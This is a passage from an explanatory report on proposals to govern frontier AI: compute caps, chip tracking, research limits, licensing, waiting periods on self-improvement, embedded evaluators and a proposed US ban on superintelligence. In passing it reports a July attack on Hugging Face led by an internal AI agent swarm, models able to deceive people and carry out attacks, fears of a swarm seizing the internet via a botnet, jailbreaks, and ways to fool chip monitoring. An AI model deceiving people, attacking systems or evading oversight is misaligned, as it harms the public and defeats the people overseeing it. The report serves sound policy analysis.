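Governments would have 120 days to find and register all larger clusters. Big data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored data centre and use them over the internet. This would affect a university department with three eight-chip servers in one building, even if it used them only to study proteins. Scher and colleagues reply that cloud computing already works this way and that very few individuals own so much hardware. Their reply seems fair for most users, but less so for a hospital that keeps its computers on site to protect patients' records.

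New chips would be relatively easy to track because few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan fabricates almost all of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features, and three firms make the specialised memory. Under Article VI, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a declared data centre. Any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

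Chips already in circulation are a much harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements and examines when enforcement would break down as the compute needed for a violation fell. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors to be able to control declared chips and track new ones even at low thresholds. Finding hidden chips would fail first, and the proposals cover it less thoroughly than the monitoring of declared facilities. Satellites can reliably spot data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, mainly by their cooling equipment. The draft agreement's limit of 16 H100s is about 600 times smaller. At the same power per chip, they would draw about 16 kilowatts.

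Koopmanschap and Barten also report that the research group Epoch AI, using public sources, located facilities that held 15% of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips and traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, and governments could surely find more by using subpoenas and spies. But between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips had no known owner. In the worked example, a thousand chips, or 0.005% of the total, are enough to reach 10^24 operations in a month. Even if a search found 99.9% of the world's chips, the rest would be enough for twenty such runs at once.

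Scher and colleagues admit that clusters of fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. They would also use sales records, rewards and asylum for whistleblowers, and short-notice inspections of suspicious sites, and would punish violators with sanctions and ultimately force. But a short-notice inspection would need the consent of both the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own secret data centre. Under the draft, the two countries would then rely on their own intelligence agencies, as they do today.

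### Checking what the chips do

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they still have to tell permitted work from forbidden work. Article VII relies on resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. One of the simpler methods is to limit the speed of the connections between chips. Large training runs need very fast connections and inference mostly doesn't, so a data centre with slow cables could answer customers' questions but not train a large model.

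If the technical body couldn't verify a facility's work, the operator would have to switch the chips off. An ordinary AI service could therefore shut down because its operator couldn't prove that no prohibited work was taking place. The authors respond that verification allows the chips to keep running at all, and that the surest alternative would be to destroy them. The authors would also permit lighter checks at military and intelligence sites, which would make the agreement easier to sign but weaken the checks where a government would be most likely to hide something.

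Most of the basic tools already exist. Barnett and colleagues saw no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments or inspecting data centres. They gave their lowest grade to chips that report their own location or enforce limits on their own use, because these don't yet have a working prototype. Until such chips exist, verification depends on on-site inspectors, which is expensive and intrusive.

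Barnett and colleagues also describe a blunter plan that avoids much of this work, a *chip production moratorium* under which countries would stop making new AI chips. Rivals would have to watch only a few dozen factories, and nobody would have to judge what a chip was computing. The plan depends on the hardware for dangerous AI not existing yet, which has become harder to believe. If each of the 20.2 million chips matched the one in the example, and someone could link them all, they could perform about 2 × 10^28 operations in a month.

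A moratorium would also harm every lawful user of AI chips, including hospitals and carmakers, and the damage would grow because the chips usually last only a few years. Barnett and colleagues defend restrictions of this general kind, arguing that controls imposed after dangerous AI has spread would be far more invasive and might not work. The draft agreement lets production continue under monitoring, on the view that the benefits of new chips are too large to give up.

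### Would a cap slow research?

A cap on training compute would last longer if it also slowed research that reduces the compute needed for training. It plausibly would, because researchers need chips to test their ideas. Barnett (2025) examined this in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*. He listed 36 techniques that developers used in the initial training of two leading open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Where the paper that introduced a technique gave enough detail, he estimated how many operations its experiments took and how fast the hardware was.

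He used these figures to simulate two kinds of cap. A *FLOP cap* limits the operations a researcher may use in a given period, for example 10^21 a month. A *hardware cap* limits the combined speed of the chips a researcher may own and use. The difference matters for techniques such as ZeRO, which divides a large model among many chips. Its inventors used hardware as fast as about 50 H100s but hardly any operations, because they needed only to show that the method worked. A tight hardware cap would have stopped them, but a FLOP cap would not have. A quarter of the 36 techniques used a negligible number of operations.

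Barnett found that two very strict caps would each have ruled out only about half of the techniques. One limited FLOP to the amount used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and the other limited hardware to eight H100s, half of what the draft agreement would leave unmonitored. The most important technique on the list, the *transformer*, was also among those that needed the least compute. Nearly all current language models are based on this design. The experiments behind it took about 4 × 10^19 operations in 2017, and the chip in the worked example could repeat them all in 28 hours. Barnett concluded that caps alone are "unlikely to dramatically slow" algorithmic progress.

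These discoveries took more compute than he estimated, because papers rarely report failed experiments and a technique that works in a small test may need much larger ones before a company trusts it. On the other hand, researchers working under a cap would waste less. He had no data on the secret methods of companies such as OpenAI and Google, and he counted techniques without weighing how much each one helped. The compute used to develop a typical new technique was growing by a factor of about two and a half each year. If that continued, the median technique in 2028 would need about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 operations, and a cap at that level might slow research after all.

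Still, the result is hard to dismiss. Barnett works at MIRI and favours strict limits on AI, so one might have expected him to find that caps work. But his finding also supports his colleagues' case for restricting research as well.

A cap as tight as the simulated ones would do a lot of damage for a modest gain in safety. It would stop any academic project that needed more than eight H100s, even if it had nothing to do with general-purpose AI. Barnett replies only that it is probably worth trading some speed for safer and less destabilising development, but the small gain in safety weakens that reply.

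### Restrictions on research

Article VIII of the draft agreement would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also cover methods for training a model on scattered clusters, which could evade monitoring, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. The technical body would classify such research as either *controlled*, meaning it could continue under supervision, or *prohibited*. Countries would have to stop people from doing, funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research.

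Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" but defend it as the lesser evil. If training becomes three times cheaper every year, inspectors must look for clusters a third of the size each year to keep the same systems out of reach. The 16-chip limit would shrink to a single chip in about two and a half years, and after that governments would have to monitor home computers or give up. On this argument, limiting what a few thousand specialists may study spares everyone else far more intrusive controls. This is probably the best argument for the research restrictions, but it holds only for people who already accept the cap.

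The proposed restrictions are meant to be narrow, leaving research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, medical diagnosis and climate modelling, free to continue. But researchers can't always know which kind of work they are doing. The inventors of the transformer were working on machine translation, which looks like a particular application, but their design turned out to suit a wide range of other tasks. A regulator in 2017 would have had to either forbid a better translation program or allow one of the decade's most important AI advances.

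Secrecy in science has precedents. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. Courts have never settled whether this is constitutional. An American law that forbade people to publish a more efficient training method would invite the same challenge, and judges would not have decades of experience to draw on, as they do with nuclear weapons.

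Enforcement would be difficult too. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 possible verification methods, including full-time auditors inside AI companies, automated review of code, sting operations and interviews with researchers. Some are not ready to use. The list includes lie detectors, for instance, but Scher notes that scientists have not established their reliability. He also knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of about eight H100 chips, which is enough for much of this research.

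Inspectors would have some advantages. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone trying to build a better frontier model would eventually have to run bigger and more visible tests. Relatively few people, probably tens of thousands worldwide, have the necessary skills, and most of them would obey the law. Scher informally estimates that criminal penalties would cut the effort that goes into frontier AI research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls the figure speculative. If effort fell to 10% and progress slowed in proportion, it would take about 21 years instead of 2.1 before a system that now needs 10^25 operations could be trained with fewer than 10^24. But those most likely to continue would include governments with secret projects, and their research may matter most.

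Restrictions on research are easier to enforce when few people can do it, but AI systems that do research would undermine that advantage. Inspectors can interview 10,000 people, but an AI system can be copied onto as many computers as its owner can find. Scher points out that monitoring machines closely would at least raise fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely. His catalogue shows how governments might enforce a ban, but he leaves open which research they should prohibit, so it doesn't show how much useful science a ban would prevent.

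### Existing models and limits on inference

The draft agreement would let people go on using existing models, including commercial services such as ChatGPT, and would not recall weights that people have already downloaded. It would forbid only modifications that exceed the limit of 10^23 operations. A firm could spend four weeks using ten chips to adapt an open-weight model to its own records without asking anyone, but it would need an exception to run a hundred chips for more than a month.

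This leniency depends on a judgement by Scher and colleagues in August 2025 that the models existing then did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. If a model can do good AI research, however, its owner can make progress just by running it, and a cap on training no longer holds back the next advance. Governments would then have to control who runs the model and for what.

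Barnett explains in his 2026 paper why this would be so much harder. A developer may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but can run the finished model on a few, well within the draft's 16-chip allowance. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so a copy fits on a portable drive. Developers also save many copies during training, and a developer who deleted them all would have no way to prove it.

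Inspectors could still look for forbidden tasks, such as weapons design, or make sure that chips run only approved models. Either control would have to cover small clusters that the draft leaves alone, and either would burden lawful users. Looking for forbidden tasks means inspecting what people ask a model to do, while allowing only approved models would stop a programmer from running a homemade model without permission. Barnett argues that governments should avoid the problem by preventing the training of such models.

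Another approach is to limit how fast AI systems may run. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, proposes capping the total computation behind any model output at 10^27 operations and the speed of the system producing it at 10^20 operations per second. Operators would have to report models above 10^25 operations or 10^18 operations per second. Aguirre estimates that 10^18 operations per second corresponds to about 1,000 H100s, so the speed cap would allow a single system roughly 100,000.

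The speed limit is meant to prevent a very large system from improving itself faster than people can react. It treats connected models as one system, because cooperating copies could otherwise each stay under the limit while exceeding it together. This makes sense in principle, but the operator would have to know which models were working together, and OpenAI's leaders did not fully know this before the July attack.

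Aguirre would have the chips enforce the caps. Each chip would hold a secret cryptographic key and connect only to other chips on an approved list. After a certain number of operations it would stop until it received a new licence. A monitoring station could check the chip's location by sending it a message and timing the signed reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is nearby.

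He believes that current chips already have the features needed for a first version, while Barnett and colleagues think that no working prototype exists yet. Much of the disagreement seems to be about whom the controls must stop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that workable but less secure versions could be ready within months, while versions able to resist a competent government would take two to five years. An early version might restrain a company that needs more chips from Nvidia, but it would be a weak basis for a treaty between the United States and China.

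Aguirre's training cap is a thousand times higher than the draft agreement's. He wrote in 2025 that it exceeded the compute of any model yet trained, so at first it would have stopped only the next generation of the largest models. He answers companies' objections by arguing that the rules would affect only a few of them, and that monitors could count operations without seeing anyone's data or models. Keep the Future Human also acknowledges drawbacks. As hardware improves, the rules would cover ever smaller clusters, and better algorithms might require lower caps or make the caps irrelevant. Aguirre concedes that, within a country, the scheme would look much like nationalising computing power. He also accepts that a compute limit would not reliably prevent dangerous systems unless it were quite low, so he combines it with licensing and strict liability.

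### The closing window

Barnett warns that a government that delays a cap because it is not convinced of the danger may be unable to impose one later if it proves necessary. His August 2026 paper lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI and rates how easily governments could undo each one.

| Area | Examples | Can governments undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Chips spread too widely to track | Difficult |
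| Hardware | Operators learn to fool the monitoring of their chips | Yes |
| Training limits | Developers learn to train large models on scattered clusters | Difficult |
| Training limits | Training keeps getting cheaper | Almost impossible |
| Dangerous models | Someone trains or releases one | Almost impossible |
| Politics | Society comes to depend on AI | Difficult |
| Politics | States refuse international inspections | Yes |

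Barnett rates five of the 15 developments as almost impossible to undo. All five concern knowledge or software, which people can copy. The four he considers reversible are mostly political, such as the influence of AI companies, since governments and voters can change their minds. Some developments make others worse. For example, cheaper training makes every untracked chip more useful to someone who wants to break the rules.

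Barnett recommends that governments talk to rival states, track chips, develop ways to monitor them, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few countries and require companies to report new capabilities. He does not ask for a halt to AI now, but these steps would keep a later one possible, and he considers their burden relatively small. They would still stop some lawful activity. For example, he suggests that governments restrict small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steer those buyers towards cloud services, so a start-up that wanted its own machines might have to rent. He argues that renting still gives broad access to computing power, but it would also make the start-up a customer of a large cloud company, which may be a competitor.

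The weakest part of the argument is its timing. Barnett admits that none of the developments has a clear point of no return, and that people may recognise such a point only after they have passed it. He concludes that governments should act early. But a warning without a date could have justified the same measures five years ago and could justify them in another five, whatever happened in between. The argument is more persuasive for measures that a government could easily cancel, such as a register of large chip clusters, than for a requirement that every new AI chip prove its location in order to work, which Barnett also suggests. Once factories had built that requirement into millions of chips, a later government might use it for purposes unrelated to superintelligence.

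## How would licensing and waiting periods work?

A compute cap forbids every training run above a threshold, however careful the developer is. Licensing lets a developer exceed the threshold if it first convinces an authority that the work is safe enough. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) calls this *approval regulation*, and American agencies have used it for decades. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design and then, separately, its production. The Food and Drug Administration follows a new drug from laboratory studies through human trials to a final review, and keeps monitoring it after it reaches patients. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission issues one permit to build a reactor and another to run it.

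In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed regulating frontier models like aircraft. Until then, Anthropic had mostly supported disclosure laws. Amodei had worried that a law written too early would require pointless paperwork and miss the real dangers. By June he thought the dangers were clear, chiefly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview.

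### From application to decision

No American law requires licensing or waiting periods for frontier models, but the proposals are detailed enough to show how they would work. The first step is to decide which developers are covered. Quartz (2026) reports that the *Advanced AI Framework*, which Anthropic (2026) published alongside the essay, would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies with over $500 million in AI revenue or over $1 billion in AI research spending. A company with $400 million in AI revenue and a $900 million AI research budget would be exempt whatever it trained, as would the developer of any model the size of DeepSeek-V3.

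The developer would then have to produce evidence. In June Amodei wanted an outside body to test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. By the end of November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted to require evidence earlier, through a risk assessment whenever a company starts to train a new frontier model or use one internally. At the start of training there is no model to test, so officials would have to judge the developer's plans, its security and the behaviour of its earlier models.

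Amodei would let either a government agency or private firms do the testing, if the government licensed and inspected the firms. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, doubts that using private testers is worthwhile. There are only about five leading American developers, so she thinks a government team could be quicker and more independent than a new industry of assessors.

Amodei describes the standard for approval in two ways. In one sentence, the authorities should block a model that doesn't meet high standards of safety, which means the developer must prove that it does. In another, they should have the power to block a model that presents unacceptable risks, which means the government must prove the danger. The difference matters most when the tests are inconclusive, because the model would then stay in the laboratory under the first standard but go on sale under the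 second.

A deadline can also determine whether a model is tested before release. In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law, which Khan examined line by line. The blueprint would require developers to have their models tested by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body, before release. But CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it anyway if CAISI missed the deadline. Suppose CAISI could test one model a month and developers submitted two. With a strict one-month deadline, half the models would be released untested. Without a deadline, twelve models would be waiting after a year, and the last would wait another year. Either way, the number of testers would affect the outcome as much as the wording of the law.

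An authority could also approve a model on conditions, for example that only vetted customers may use its hacking abilities. If a danger appeared later, the authority could suspend the licence while the developer fixed the fault, or withdraw it permanently. Amodei's June proposal includes this power to reverse a release. Reversal works for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because the developer can switch off access. Nobody can recall open weights, so officials have to make the right decision before the weights are released.

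### When a refusal amounts to a ban

Refusing a licence only delays a model if the developer can fix the faults listed in the refusal, but it amounts to a ban if nobody knows how to meet the standard. A rule against *jailbreaks*, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards, could easily become such a ban. In June 2026 the US government objected to a jailbreak in Anthropic's model Fable 5. Anthropic replied that the same standard, applied to everyone, "would essentially halt all new model deployments", as quoted in FGS Global's *AI Policy Newsletter June 26 2026* (2026). Anthropic was defending its own product, but no developer has shown that it can prevent every jailbreak.

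Some people would welcome a licensing standard that nobody can meet. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, doubts that researchers are within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to make superintelligent AI safe. If he is right, a licence requiring that confidence would ban superintelligence for now, without legislators having to vote for an explicit ban.

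A slow decision can have much the same effect as a refusal. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a model that waited a year for approval might be worth little by the time it was released. Licensing can also be worse for a developer than an open ban, because the developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model before officials turn it down.

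### Permission to train, use, release and export

A licence can apply at several stages, and each stage gives officials different evidence.

| Permission | What officials can examine | What they may miss |
|---|---|---|
| To train a model | Plans, security and earlier models | Abilities that nobody predicted |
| To use it internally | The trained model | Accidents during training |
| To release it | The trained model and its safeguards | Accidents before release |
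| To export it, or the chips behind it | The buyer and the destination | Accidents and misuse at home |

Many American proposals focus on release. The July bill text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, and excludes sharing it mainly for development or evaluation. A company that ran a model only for its own staff would not be deploying it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, does cover internal use, but it only requires disclosure and doesn't let the state decide whether that use may continue. According to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must register with the state and regularly submit summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models.

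The attack on Hugging Face, which an internal model led, showed that controls on deployment alone leave a gap. In June Amodei wanted the government to be able to block deployment, and in November he accordingly extended that power to training and internal use. The extended power is far more intrusive, because an inspector who approves internal use needs to know what a company's researchers do day to day, rather than visit occasionally to check a finished product.

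### A speed limit on self-improvement

By September, Amodei was worried about AI systems that help build better AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked the whole industry to slow down, and linked this request to *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers. Current models can deceive people and carry out attacks, so researchers can study those problems directly. He believed an extra year or two of such study would greatly reduce the risk. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm more capable than the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers.

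Amodei's plan in September was to place independent evaluators inside each company, agree limits among developers in democracies, and then seek an understanding with China. He asked for government support with the second step because competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. But he also urged companies to begin setting standards voluntarily, because legislation takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

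The November essay added a waiting period. For the first 60 to 90 days after a developer trained a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities, nobody could use it to make future frontier models more capable. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that safety work would be exempt. The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026) reports that Amodei asked Congress to impose the wait by law. Anthropic now observes a 14-day version and has also postponed its next large training run.

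Customers could use the new model during the wait if it had passed any tests required for release. The company's safety researchers could study it, but the staff who build the next model would have to use the old one. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

A simple calculation shows why the comparison is apt. Suppose a developer needs a fixed number of days to build each generation with the help of the last one, and makes no progress while it waits. In a 360-day year, it could complete this many generations:

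| Days to build one generation | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3 | 2.7 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12 | 8.2 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 72 | 18.9 | 5.5 | 3.8 |

A waiting period has the most effect when self-improvement is fastest. A 60-day wait keeps the developer below six generations a year however quickly the machines work, while a 14-day wait would allow up to about 25. The table overstates the effect because developers would keep working with the previous model during the wait. It also counts generations rather than progress, and a developer could respond by making each generation a larger step.

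Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, used a more detailed model. He assumed that a 60 to 90 day wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, however small. This delayed his median forecast for the full automation of AI research by about two months, and his forecast for AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. With Anthropic's 14-day wait, the delays were about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. He stresses that these estimates are very uncertain. Even the longest of these delays is well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September, unless the agency used its power to extend the wait.

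Lifland supports the waiting period but wants it to be longer, and would prefer to pause AI research while the United States negotiated with China. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar responded to the November essay by calling again for a ban. Amodei still thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable. He fears that authoritarian states would get ahead, and believes that companies can build AI safely.

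A waiting period is easier to administer than a licence because officials only need to judge whether a model is significantly better than the last one, not how dangerous it is. But a developer could evade it by making a series of improvements that are each too small to count. A company could also exploit the exemption for safety work by describing much of its ordinary research as safety research, since training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful.

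Open weights would create a larger gap. If a developer published a new model's weights on the first day, a laboratory abroad could use them at once to build something better. A government would have to forbid publication until the wait ended or accept that the rule bound only some developers. Forbidding publication for three months would modestly harm most users of open models, but it would turn a limit on internal research into a restriction on release.

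Amodei's last principle is a capability limit. The government would block the training or deployment of models that crossed capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. He prefers this to a compute cap and would let a body such as CAISI set the thresholds, but he doesn't say what they should be. A model's abilities also remain hard to predict before training.

### Evaluators inside the company

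Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether the company is following the 14-day rule. Anthropic decides when a model counts as new and which research counts as safety work.

Amodei proposes *embedded evaluators*, independent experts with roughly the same access as employees. They would check whether a company follows its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. He compares them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic promised in September to admit embedded evaluators and has since begun to do so. OpenAI made a similar promise.

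This kind of access is nearly essential for a waiting period. An evaluator who visits once a year to test a model can't see which models the company's engineers use from day to day. Someone with access to the company's internal records might, as METR and Redwood's investigators could reconstruct the July attack from the agents' messages. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog thezvi, finds that companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, because they want to protect trade secrets. A law could require the access and punish evaluators who leaked what they saw. It would also have to specify who pays the evaluators, since one who depends on a company for the next contract has a reason to be lenient.

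### Europe and the certification of states

The European Union can already remove a model from the market, although it doesn't license models in advance. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a *systemic risk*. The developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, examine the model and, if necessary, require the developer to fix a problem, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

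Under the European approach, developers don't have to wait before every release, but the public is exposed to a dangerous model until the Commission acts. The Act also doesn't regulate most research and testing done before a model goes on sale, so it would have done little about the July attack. And a foreign developer can respond to an order by leaving the European market. European users would then lose access to the model, but everyone else would still be exposed to it.

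A national licence loses much of its value if developers can move to a country without one. To address this, Robert Trager and colleagues proposed in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023) that an international organisation certify states instead of companies. Each state would license and inspect its own developers, and the organisation would check whether the state's laws and enforcement met a common minimum. Certified states would refuse to import products that relied on AI from uncertified states, and could refuse to sell chips to those states. Similarly, in civil aviation, international auditors assess national regulators, and a country can turn away airlines from states with poor oversight.

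International inspectors would not need to see any company's code, which should make the plan easier to accept than the inspections in MIRI's draft treaty. But trade penalties would fall on people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A furniture factory in an uncertified country might lose its foreign customers because it used a local AI system to plan deliveries. China might also see the minimum standard as a way to exclude it. When Amodei proposed his slowdown in September, the state-run Global Times called it an attempt to curb China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies" (quoted in Alberto, *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*).

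### Who writes the rules, and who checks the regulator?

*Regulatory capture* occurs when an industry gains so much influence over its regulator that the rules serve the industry. The risk is unusually high in AI because the companies know more about the models than anyone else. Under OpenAI's blueprint, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it tests. Khan warns that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from the most technically capable party.

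Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, takes the objection further. Freedom Bunker quotes him as saying that rules for companies with large legal teams let those companies write the rules and shut others out. The thresholds partly answer this, because a company near the threshold can probably afford an audit. At the price given earlier for H100s, the 10,000 chips needed to reach 10^25 operations in a month would cost about $300 million. Delay may harm a newcomer more than fees, because a newcomer with only one model earns nothing until officials finish examining it, while an established company can keep selling its existing model. Khan describes OpenAI's proposed tests as a tollbooth at the point where a start-up reaches the frontier. A government could reduce the established companies' advantage by testing first-time applicants first and paying for the tests itself.

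Le Pogam also complains that Amodei devotes pages to controlling AI and none to controlling the officials who could shut it down. This is unfair, because in June Amodei wanted to limit the blocking power to the four dangers and protect companies against political favouritism, and he wrote a whole section on the abuse of state power. In November he asked for a well-defined process that would prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. His proposals still have a real weakness, because he has not said who would appoint the officials, how a company could appeal, or what would happen if a president wanted to punish a developer. Lifland thinks disputed judgements are unavoidable because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would still give the government the power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own profits.

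The most serious objection to licensing may be that the science is immature. Khan points out that there are no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or recursive self-improvement, and that even tests for help with cyberattacks and biological weapons are unsettled. OpenAI's blueprint uses the term "severe risk" without defining it. Khan compares this with a 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks. Four years later, officials had still not settled which incidents companies must report under it. If Congress overrode state AI laws before the federal tests were ready, there could be a period with neither state laws nor federal tests.

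Developers can also game a weak test. Mowshowitz suspects that an unwilling company could easily satisfy any risk-report requirement on paper. He notes that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California law and keeps another as its own policy. Amodei concedes part of the problem in a footnote to his June essay, writing that in Anthropic's experience, requirements that turn out to matter little can take up 95% of compliance effort, while some of the largest risks were never covered. A company can rewrite its own requirements within weeks, but Congress may take years. This is a good reason to keep detailed tests out of the statute and let an agency update them, though doing so makes the safeguards against capture more important.

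### What American law allows

Mark and Scher examined whether an approval regime would survive in American courts. They think the obstacles are manageable, but only for certain designs. Their optimism deserves some caution, because both work for organisations concerned with the dangers of advanced AI and consider such a regime sound policy.

Courts have sometimes treated software as speech, which the First Amendment protects. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein challenged rules that required a licence to export Snuffle, an encryption program he had written. A district court sided with him. An appeals court distinguished the source code that programmers read from the object code that only machines use. The Supreme Court never heard the case, so the law remains unsettled. Mark and Scher conclude that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write, read and discuss,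 but not weights, since nobody uses billions of numbers to express an idea to another person. They think it also protects text that people produce with a model, as the user's own speech.

If a court treated the release of a model as speech, a licence would be a *prior restraint*, a restriction imposed before the speech occurs. Courts presume that a direct ban on publication is unconstitutional. To defend one, the government must show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, which would be hard to do for a scientific paper on cheaper training. Mark and Scher therefore expect secrecy rules for AI research to face a much harder test than licences for models.

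Judges are more tolerant of a licensing procedure with strong safeguards. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required officials to decide quickly and to go to court to prove the case for suppression, with prompt review by a judge. The same safeguards in an AI law would favour release whenever the evidence was inconclusive, which might suit free speech better than public safety. A fixed waiting period is probably less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because it limits how a company uses a tool and doesn't stop anyone from publishing. An agency's power to extend the wait indefinitely would be easier to challenge.

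Administrative law is a bigger obstacle to licensing. Under the *major questions doctrine*, an agency cannot claim authority over a matter of great economic and political importance unless Congress has clearly granted it, so a president could not safely base a national licence on old statutes. The executive order of June 2026 set up a process for testing frontier models, but Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) calls the process formally voluntary. Amodei wanted the government to make testing compulsory, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Even with a new law, an agency usually has to publish each proposed rule, invite comments and explain its decision. Developers could release several models in that time. Congress could let the agency change thresholds quickly within set limits.

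The Fourteenth Amendment requires states to treat people equally and to follow fair procedures before taking away their liberty or property. The Fifth Amendment places similar duties on the federal government. Mark and Scher expect few problems under either amendment, but they advise legislators to specify what a developer is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. A company that already holds a licence has a stronger claim to a hearing than one that has only applied, so a law that allowed emergency suspensions would need to provide a prompt hearing afterwards.

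The design most likely to survive is a licence for models and their weights, created by Congress, limited to named dangers, and subject to deadlines and appeal. Legislators have so far preferred weaker measures. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that copied existing industry practice became law. The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the shape of any AI legislation is still unclear. In September, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, and the Democrats don't have enough seats to override his veto on their own.

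## What would a ban on superintelligence prohibit?

Representative Greg Casar had already introduced a ban on superintelligence when he called for one in response to Amodei's November essay. He and Senator Bernie Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026, less than two months after the attack on Hugging Face. Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced it in the House as H.R. 10538 the next day, according to The Standard. The bill would ban superintelligence permanently. It would also pause the development of other advanced AI, then require government approval for the work that resumed. No developer has announced a superintelligence, so most of the early harm to developers and users would come from the pause and from a clause that bans less capable systems.

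### The pause and the new department

The pause would cover systems trained with at least 10^25 operations, which is roughly GPT-4's training scale. By June 2025, the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models at that scale. The pause would not cover DeepSeek-V3. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year, so the rule could tighten as training became cheaper.

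According to The Standard, the pause would last until the department was fully staffed and had set the required safety rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, and developers could not deploy any they had not already released. The rule against modification could make existing products less safe. If someone found a new jailbreak in a released model, the developer could not retrain the model to resist it and would have to rely on outside filters or withdraw the product. A hospital halfway through adapting a large open-weight model to its own records would also have to stop. An exception for safety repairs would allow developers to retrain against jailbreaks, though they might stretch it to cover ordinary improvements.

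Nobody can say how long the pause would last. The Department of Homeland Security took over most of its component agencies about three months after Congress created it in 2002, but their staff already worked for the government. A Department of Artificial Intelligence would have to hire many of its experts from the companies whose work was paused. "Fully staffed" is also a strange condition, because large organisations nearly always have vacancies. Depending on their view of AI, a president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or could fill them quickly and issue undemanding rules.

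After the pause, companies would need authorisation to develop or distribute the most advanced models and approval to deploy them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The department could inspect a model before release, or order its owner to disconnect it from the internet, modify it or disable it. Officials would also supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence, according to the sponsors' press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. Ordinary frontier development could therefore resume under a system much like the one Amodei wants, but with a more powerful agency in charge.

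### Prison and the corporate death penalty

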